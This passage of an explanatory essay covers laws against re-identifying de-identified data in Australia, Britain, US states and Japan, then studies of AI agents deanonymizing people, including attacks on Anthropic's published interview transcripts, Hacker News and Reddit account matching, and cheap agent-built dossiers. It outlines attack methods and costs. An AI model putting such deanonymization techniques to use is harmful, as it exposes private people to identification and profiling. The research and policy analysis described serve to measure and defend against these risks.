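The government's lawyers also assured the committee that saying a dataset *could* be re-identified would not be an offense. Researchers outside the exemptions would therefore be allowed to describe a weakness but not to demonstrate it. But Narayanan admits that people take an attack much more seriously when it reveals identities.

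The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee recommended by majority that the bill pass. It accepted that the bill did not cover most university researchers, and thought the backdating was fair because the announcement had been specific. Labor and Greens senators dissented, objecting that the bill punished research in the public interest while agencies that published badly protected data faced no criminal penalty. The government replied that such agencies might already be in breach of the Privacy Act.

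The bill stalled in the Senate without Labor and Greens support. In August 2018 the government was still considering amendments, according to Computerworld's *Government hasn't given up on 're-identification' bill* (2018). The bill lapsed in 2019.

### The patients

In December 2016, while the bill was before the Senate, the Melbourne team told the department that outsiders could identify patients too. They waited a year before publishing, partly to give the department time to act. iTnews' *Health open data bungle meant Aussies could be identified* reports that the team had used facts available online to match records to seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a football player.

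This attack relied on the time between events and did not require breaking any scrambled numbers. Suppose a politician had children on March 3, 2006, and June 10, 2009, which are 1,195 days apart. If the department moved her dates forward by five days, the file would show births on March 8 and June 15, still 1,195 days apart. An attacker can look for a woman born in the right year, in the right region, with two births exactly that far apart and within 14 days of the real dates, and very few records are likely to fit.

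The privacy commissioner nevertheless concluded in March 2018 that the file did not contain patients' personal information. In his view, identifying patients took too much effort, and an attacker could not easily confirm a match because 90% of Australians were not in the file. If a politician was not in it, a stranger's record might still match the politician's details.

That objection weakens as the attacker learns more. Suppose the chance that a random person in the file fits the known details is one in 100 million. With 2.5 million people in the file, the chance of a coincidental match is about 2.5%, while the politician has a 10% chance of being in the file herself. If exactly one record fits, the probability that it is hers is about

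0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025) = 82%.

Knowing one more fact that makes a coincidence ten times less likely raises this to 98%. The commissioner thought the researchers had likely identified a few people correctly, but could not be certain. The researchers objected that his finding contradicted what they had shown him.

He did find that the department had broken the law by exposing doctors, using reversible scrambling and failing to assess the risk properly. It had relied on an earlier review of prescription data that went to fewer than 20 approved clients in 2016, which carried a very different risk from a public download. The department gave a legally enforceable promise to improve. The government had already issued a new procedure for publishing sensitive records, and it limited the Medicare data to approved research organizations. The attack on the doctors' numbers therefore led to controlled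 access within months, and the bill played no part in that.

Researchers can also come under pressure without a criminal law. In September 2018 the head of the health department wrote to the University of Melbourne's vice-chancellor about re-identification. Teague obtained the correspondence in 2020 through a freedom of information request (Teague 2020, *Correspondence on re-identification of data*). In March 2020 the *Guardian* reported that she had left the university after the department pressured it over her work.

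### The British offense

In the United Kingdom, section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it a crime to "knowingly or recklessly" re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it. Using the re-identified data is a separate offense. Offenders can be fined but not imprisoned.

While the bill was in Parliament, the lawyer Duffy asked in *Data, disclosure & de-identification* (2018) whether it would "make criminals of us all," since people often re-identify data from context alone. The final Act has a long list of defenses, including for people who reasonably believe that the data is about themselves or that the person concerned would consent. Journalists and academics have a defense if they intend to publish and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies the re-identification.

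There is also a separate defense for people who test de-identification. According to section 172 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the tester must have:

- acted in order to test whether the de-identification worked;
- not intended to cause, or threaten to cause, damage or distress to anyone;
- reasonably believed that the public interest justified the re-identification in the circumstances; and
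- told the Information Commissioner (the national regulator) or the organization responsible for the de-identification without undue delay, and if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

These conditions would suit the Melbourne researchers well, except that they reported the flaw to the statistics bureau, which was neither the regulator nor the department responsible. The message got through the same day, but a British tester who relied on a third party to pass it on would be taking a risk. Being able to report to the regulator is valuable because, as Culnane and colleagues told the Australian senators, some authorities react badly to news of their own mistakes.

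The 72-hour deadline may be a problem for researchers who need weeks to find out whether a match is right. The academic defense has no deadline, so a university team could rely on that, but a hobbyist may have only the testing defense. In either case the defendant has to prove the defense in court, which may deter a cautious person even if the case is strong. There seem to be no reported prosecutions for re-identification under the Act, so it is unclear how strictly a court would read the conditions or whether the offense has deterred anyone.

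### Contracts, US states and Japan

Other bans cover narrower groups. Washington and Vermont bind only the people who receive certain hospital files, who must promise not to identify patients. California went further in 2020 by prohibiting anyone from re-identifying patient data de-identified under the HIPAA rules and requiring contracts for selling such data to include the same prohibition. The law makes exceptions for some research under federal ethics rules and for testers hired by the data holder, but not for reporters who test a file uninvited. Texas had already passed a ban in 2001 on re-identifying patients without any required consent.

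Japan amended its privacy law in 2015 to let companies share "anonymously processed" data without people's consent. In exchange, companies that receive it may not compare it with other information to find out who the people are. The regulator can order a company to stop, and disobeying the order is a crime. The ban took effect in May 2017. A few months earlier, the Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaign group, had warned the Australian Senate that no comparable country had such a law in force.

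Japan's rule applies mainly to businesses and punishes them only after a warning, so it is less threatening to outside researchers than Australia's bill would have been. But it lets a company attempt re-identification once without facing a criminal charge.

### Australia's second attempt

The discussion paper for a later review of Australia's Privacy Act proposed bringing the bill back with amendments, as Sadler reports in *Govt has another go at criminalising data re-identification*. Teague compared this to banning Geiger counters downwind of Chernobyl.

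By 2023 the proposal was narrower. iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent* reports that the government committed to criminal penalties for "malicious" re-identification with intent to harm someone. Mondaq's *De-identified data and AI* describes the commitment only as an agreement to consult further.

Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* instead created offenses of doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details in a menacing or harassing way. These might apply to someone who re-identified a record and posted the patient's name and address online, but not to someone who used the match without publishing it.

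The Attorney-General's Department released a draft of the next round of reform, the *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*, on August 31, 2026. None of its six schedules creates a re-identification offense. It would define data as de-identified only "at a particular time, or in particular circumstances." In the accompanying paper, *Privacy Reform*, the department expects organizations to manage the foreseeable risk that someone will re-identify their data later. That puts the duty on data holders, as the dissenting senators had wanted. In September the government had not yet introduced the draft to Parliament, and the bill might not proceed, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms*.

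### Whom would a ban deter?

The best argument for a ban is that it can help people whose data is already public. Nobody can recall the 1,500 downloads of the Medicare file, and better protection for future releases does nothing for the people in it. A contract does not help either, because the people who downloaded the file signed nothing. A criminal law applies to everyone in the country who has a copy, however they got it.

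A law against re-identification is most likely to deter companies and their employees. An insurer that wanted to match the Medicare file with its own customers would need analysts, managers and probably lawyers to agree. Some of them would refuse to commit a crime, and any of them could report it. Outside researchers cannot see what happens on the insurer's computers, so publishing attacks does little to stop this kind of misuse.

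A ban is much weaker against people who work alone, anonymously or abroad. The privacy regulator warned the senators that Australian law might not reach foreign recipients of the data. The Law Council of Australia thought the criminal standard of proof would make enforcement difficult, and in some cases almost impossible. Secret re-identification leaves little trace, so prosecutors would usually need an informant.

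A ban would most easily catch people who announce what they did, as researchers do to expose weaknesses. But nobody has counted how many researchers a ban, or the threat of one, has silenced. The Melbourne team published its re-identification of patients while the backdated bill was still pending, and Teague told iTnews that she was not worried. The team had university posts and a good chance of exemption, but people with less protection might have kept quiet.

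A ban can also make data holders careless. Before releasing the Medicare file, the health department considered legal restrictions that would make identification attempts unlawful. It also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone with the skill to decrypt the doctors' numbers would try. Researchers decrypted them within six weeks. Making re-identification a crime would lower the chance of an attempt in the formula that US experts use, and so justify releasing a more detailed file. If the law deterred fewer people than the expert assumed, patients would be less safe than without it.

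### Wording that spares the people who report

Culnane and colleagues proposed punishing harmful uses of data and leaving re-identification itself legal. They gave the senators hypothetical cases to test the bill. The table applies the three main versions of the offense to some of those cases. Several answers are judgments about how a court would probably decide.

| Case | Australian bill, 2016 | UK offense, 2018 | Malicious re-identification only |
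|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher finds a politician's record and mails it to him as a warning | Crime, unless exempt | Defense available if she reports it promptly | No crime |
| Journalist reveals a man's HIV status to embarrass him | Probably exempt as journalism | Probably a crime | Crime |
| Bank finds customers with terminal illnesses and cuts off their credit | Crime | Crime | Unclear, since the bank wants to avoid losses |
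| Woman looks up her husband's record at his request | Crime on a plain reading | Defense available | No crime |

The 2016 bill handles the cases worst, because it might have punished the wife and spared the journalist. An offense that requires intent to harm protects researchers best, but it could miss the companies that a ban is most likely to deter, because they usually act for profit. The British version handles all four cases sensibly, but it makes honest testers prove their innocence.

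A better offense would start from the British one and cover anyone who, without permission, uses de-identified data to identify a person or to make a decision about them. In another of the Melbourne team's cases, a bank could strip the names from its customer list, match it to the health file, mark each record "refuse credit" and then link only that mark back to its customers. The second part of the offense is needed because the bank would never have put a name to a health record. The law should also define "de-identified" by what the data holder did to the data, as the British one largely does. If the term means that nobody can reasonably identify the people, then anyone who easily identifies them can argue that the data was never de-identified and that no crime occurred.

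The testing defense should be open to everyone, whatever their employer, and should not require a minister's permission. Once a defendant produces some evidence that they met its conditions, prosecutors should have to disprove the defense. The reporting period should start when the tester has good reason to believe that a match is right, and a report to the regulator should be enough. Testers should still have to limit how many people they identify and keep the names confidential, because people lose privacy even when the tester means well.

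The same protection for researchers would have to override contracts. Otherwise an agency could give the file only to people who promise not to test it for re-identification, and then sue a researcher for doing what the criminal law allows.

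## Does the cycle still work when AI agents can run the attacks?

Until recently, few people had the skill and patience to carry out the attacks that such laws would punish or protect. Erlich's group spent three to seven hours identifying each family of DNA donors. AI agents, programs that can search the web and work through a task with little supervision, can now do comparable work in minutes. In December 2025, a researcher used widely available AI models to run a re-identification attack on data that an AI company had released the day before.

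### The Anthropic interviews

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. A version of its Claude model had conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. The company had recruited 1,000 people in a range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists through websites that pay people for small online tasks. According to Anthropic (2025), all the participants had agreed to the release.

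Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, looked at the scientists' interviews because she wondered how she would have answered the questions. The interviewer first asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. Such a description is a quasi-identifier because few projects share the same problem, methods and results, and scientists publish their projects under their own names.

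*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned published work. Using AI models with web search, Li found the right publication for six of the 24. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The AI had rated seven matches as very likely, but Li rejected one because that scientist's main project still seemed to be under review.

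Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews she tried but less than 5% of all the scientists. Some of the six were theses with a single author, but a match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Nobody who knew the participants' names confirmed the matches. Li relied on agreement in many small details, such as procedures, timelines and the makeup of the team, which makes coincidence unlikely.

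The interviews could embarrass participants, some of whom doubted their own technical skills, criticized colleagues, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

On December 5, Li asked Anthropic in writing to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants, and ask for their consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." It then edited the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. By January 8, 2026, it had done nothing more. A spokesperson later said that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity, according to Northeastern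 University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*.

Li thinks participants may have expected more protection than they got. The AI interviewer had assured the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you," and she notes that Anthropic has not published the full consent process. She also found that the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that identified people only when combined, so a scientist could avoid naming anyone and still reveal enough to be identified.

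Anthropic's reply makes a good case that it had permission to publish, but it does not show that participants understood how easily a stranger could identify them. The Personal Genome Project made its volunteers pass an exam on that risk, and even then Meyer and Angrist disagreed about what the volunteers had accepted. Advice to leave out identifying details is also hard to follow when the first question asks participants for a full account of their research. But if Anthropic's reply is accurate, Li did not expose a broken promise, and the company learned nothing new about its data, so it had little reason to change the data.

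### What Anthropic did with later interviews

In one week that same December, Anthropic used its AI interviewer to question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, presents statistics and selected quotations, most labeled with only a country and sometimes a type of job. Staff checked the quotations by hand for identifying details. Anthropic did not announce that it would release full transcripts.

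Publishing only a sentence or two was safer because it gives an attacker much less to match than a whole interview. But the attack does not seem to be the reason Anthropic published this way. On December 4, the day before Li's report, Anthropic had already told prospective participants that its findings might include "anonymized responses," a promise it had not made to the 1,250 professionals.

Anthropic changed its terms for participants the following spring. The table compares the terms for the December sessions with those for sessions after March 23, 2026.

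| | December 2025 | After March 23, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic may publish | Its results | Summaries and de-identified responses, in line with the participant's choices |
| Who may see individual responses | Staff who need to | Staff who need to, and selected outside researchers or journalists, in line with the participant's choices |
| Links to other data | Only in anonymized form | Summaries of how people use Claude, and the same person's answers in other studies |

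The new terms allow Anthropic to share more than before. They also disclose this to participants and refer to choices participants can make during the session, which is closer to the informed consent Li wanted. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, and neither set of terms seems to cover the 1,250 professionals. The only change Anthropic clearly made in response to the attack was to edit the dataset's description.

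One version of Anthropic's help pages also describes responses as "de-linked" from the user's ID, while another uses "de-identified" for the same step. "De-linked" is more accurate, because removing an account number does not change what the person told the interviewer.

### Linking accounts by what people write

In February 2026 a second team, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, attacked the same transcripts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists. By the team's own judgment, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. That is three more correct identifications than Li made, although nobody can fully verify either result.

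They mainly studied pseudonymous accounts, in which people post under an invented name. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

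The team then ran larger tests in which an AI system had to match two sets of profiles. For comparison, the team adapted the attack that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix data. That attack needs data in neat columns, such as film ratings and dates, whereas an AI model can read ordinary prose. At its best, the AI system reached 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost zero recall for the older method. The table gives the results at a stricter setting, where 99% of the claimed matches were correct.

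| Task | Recall, older method | Recall, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments in different communities | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | Almost 0% | About a third |

People who wrote more were much easier to match. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

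Having more possible accounts to search gave only limited protection. The system's recall in matching LinkedIn profiles to accounts fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would be 45% with a million. They accept that these figures may be too high for ordinary users, since people who link their accounts to their real names have less reason to be careful.

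Most people do not have a second account to find, which makes accurate matching harder. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is weak because they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. Suppose an attacker tries a million people, of whom 100 have a match. A recall of 9% gives nine correct matches, so a precision of 90% allows only one wrong match among the other 999,900 people. Even if the system made no mistakes on the 5,000 people tested, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would produce about 600 wrong matches and a precision below 2%.

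Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms should detect automated copying and limit how much user data anyone can download, and that AI companies should watch for misuse. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block this misuse, because it looks so much like ordinary research. No platform or AI company seems to have publicly announced a change because of the study, although one of its co-authors, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic.

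This silence is less surprising than the silence of the states that ignored Sweeney's attack. Washington could make the ages and ZIP codes in its hospital file less precise, but Reddit cannot do the same to its users' comments, because people visit the site to read them. Sweeney's cycle requires a data holder that can fix the weakness, and here much of the fix would depend on millions of users each revealing less.

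### Can text still be de-identified?

A hospital can decide which columns in a table an outsider might know, but in an interview any phrase might be a quasi-identifier. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how much protection remains after someone removes the obvious details.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) tests this with 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, so the researchers know every right answer without exposing anyone's real interview. They masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews and had several AI models try to identify the people. At least one model succeeded for 85.3% of the sample. An outside attacker would do worse, because the models may give different names and the attacker would not know which was right. The test also included only people with enough public information about them to fill an interview.

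Part of the danger came from what the models had learned in training. Without web search, models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people. With search, the models recognized the right person in over 88% of cases where a page about them appeared in the results. Instructing the models to respect privacy stopped some of them from giving names, but they still found the right person in up to 62% of interviews.

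Even a text with no personal details may reveal its author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) asked AI models to identify the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have remembered them. Its success depended on how much of the author's other writing had been in its training data, so the result applies mainly to people who publish a lot, such as academics, and much less to a hospital patient who has written little online.

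Older evidence was mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite tests in which commercial tools for removing personal details left enough clues to infer sensitive facts. They also cite one in which the best AI models of the time, which were weaker than today's, struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

A more promising defense is to have an AI model rewrite the text. The method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) identifies an interview's main subject, keeps the details about it, and makes the rest vaguer. It also looks for combinations of phrases that someone could search for online. This would suit Anthropic's interviews, since a researcher studying how scientists use AI usually doesn't need to know which protein they work on. It would work less well if someone later wanted to compare how biologists and physicists use AI for particular experiments. Yakowitz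 and Ohm disagreed over the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness in tables, and it has no general solution in text either.

Lermen and colleagues also write that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and assume simpler kinds of attack. They are right about k-anonymity, but differential privacy's guarantee holds against an AI agent too. Differential privacy is harder to apply to interviews than to counts, because adding much noise to an interview changes what the person said.

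### Does publishing a cheap attack still help?

Li and Lermen and colleagues justified publication in the same way. They argued that anyone with ordinary AI tools could already carry out the attack, so describing it added little danger, while keeping quiet would leave people unaware of it.

Rescorla's reasoning about software flaws supports publishing attacks up to a point, because a criminal is more likely to find the same weakness anyway if the attack is easy. But although anyone could attack 1,250 interviews about AI, people with bad intentions might not think of it. Readers can learn from a news story which file to try, as Barth-Jones complained after a journalist identified a Personal Genome Project volunteer.

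Both teams withheld their code and instructions, which suggests they thought publication still carried some risk. This protected the participants but made the results hard to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the correct number of identified scientists is six, nine or something else. Artificial interviews like those in *AgentDoxx* avoid this problem, because researchers can measure the danger without having to protect anyone's identity.

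Attackers also need outside information about named people, and AI agents have made this information cheaper to collect. In December 2026, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026) that an agent using only sources anyone can search online answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the cost at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators. The researchers also produced full dossiers on about 140 people for about $100 each. Of the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full, 80% found at least one thing that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

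This agent starts with a name, so it does not re-identify anyone by itself. But an attacker could match a dossier of someone's jobs, relatives and movements with a hospital file. Sweeney had to search newspapers for 81 people who had been in the hospital. An employer could now afford to collect far more about each employee.

Cheaper attacks also affect the law. The Illinois Appellate Court wanted to know how many people could repeat Sweeney's work on the cancer records. Li's figures suggest that almost anyone with an internet connection could repeat her work on the interviews with scientists. European regulators can also use the published price of $0.50 as evidence under the GDPR, even if other attackers learn nothing from it.

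The published attacks on text resemble Dinur and Nissim's proof more than the Weld match, because they cast doubt on a whole kind of release. After Li's attack, a careful editor could remove the project descriptions, but *AgentDoxx* and Iyyer give little reason to think the remaining text would be safe. A data holder that takes these attacks seriously will publish summaries or use controlled access, which protects people but gives researchers less to work with.

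People in older files become easier to identify even if nobody publishes a new attack. Li expects that more of the interviewed scientists will become identifiable as they publish the projects they described. The conference reviews in Iyyer's test had not changed since 2020, but models had become able to recognize who wrote them. A file in Sweeney's cycle became unsafe when someone thought of a new attack, but now a better model from an AI company can also make it unsafe. A data holder that waits for a published attack may therefore act too late.

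### Testing data before release

Data holders can use the same agents to attack their own data before releasing it. At Li's price, trying the attack on all 1,250 interviews would have cost at most $625. Cohen had to search by hand to find three edX students, and few holders would have paid for that kind of work on every release.

A hospital could also check an agent's matches against the true names, whereas Li had to decide whether each one was right. Anthropic recruited people through other websites and may not have known all their names, but it could have paid some of them to check the agent's guesses. *AgentDoxx* adds that the steps an agent takes to identify someone can show which passages revealed who they were, so an editor would know what to change.

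Anthropic did test a later release. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations. The groups never saw the conversations. Claude sorted the conversations into clusters and described each cluster, and the system dropped any cluster with too few people in it.

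Before publishing the clusters in August 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude use, with more available, to try to re-identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they could not identify anyone. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source program, but not to any person or small group using it. Anthropic now plans to require many more people in each cluster and to test future releases with the Imperial team's method.

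This is a small version of Sweeney's cycle, completed before the data was public. It does not show that Li's attack changed the company's practice, because Anthropic says it ordered the test to give more researchers access. The test also used the safer kind of data, since a description of a large group contains much less about any one person than an interview does. The result would therefore be weak evidence about whether Anthropic could safely publish transcripts again.

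Testing with AI agents can itself leak patient information, because an agent that searches the web for a patient's unusual illness sends those details to a search engine. A hospital would therefore have to test artificial records or search a private copy of public sources. Testing with a weak agent can also make data look safer than it is. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would have the most capable AI models available, but the Imperial team could only use the models of 2026, and anyone who downloads the clusters can try again in 2030 with newer models.
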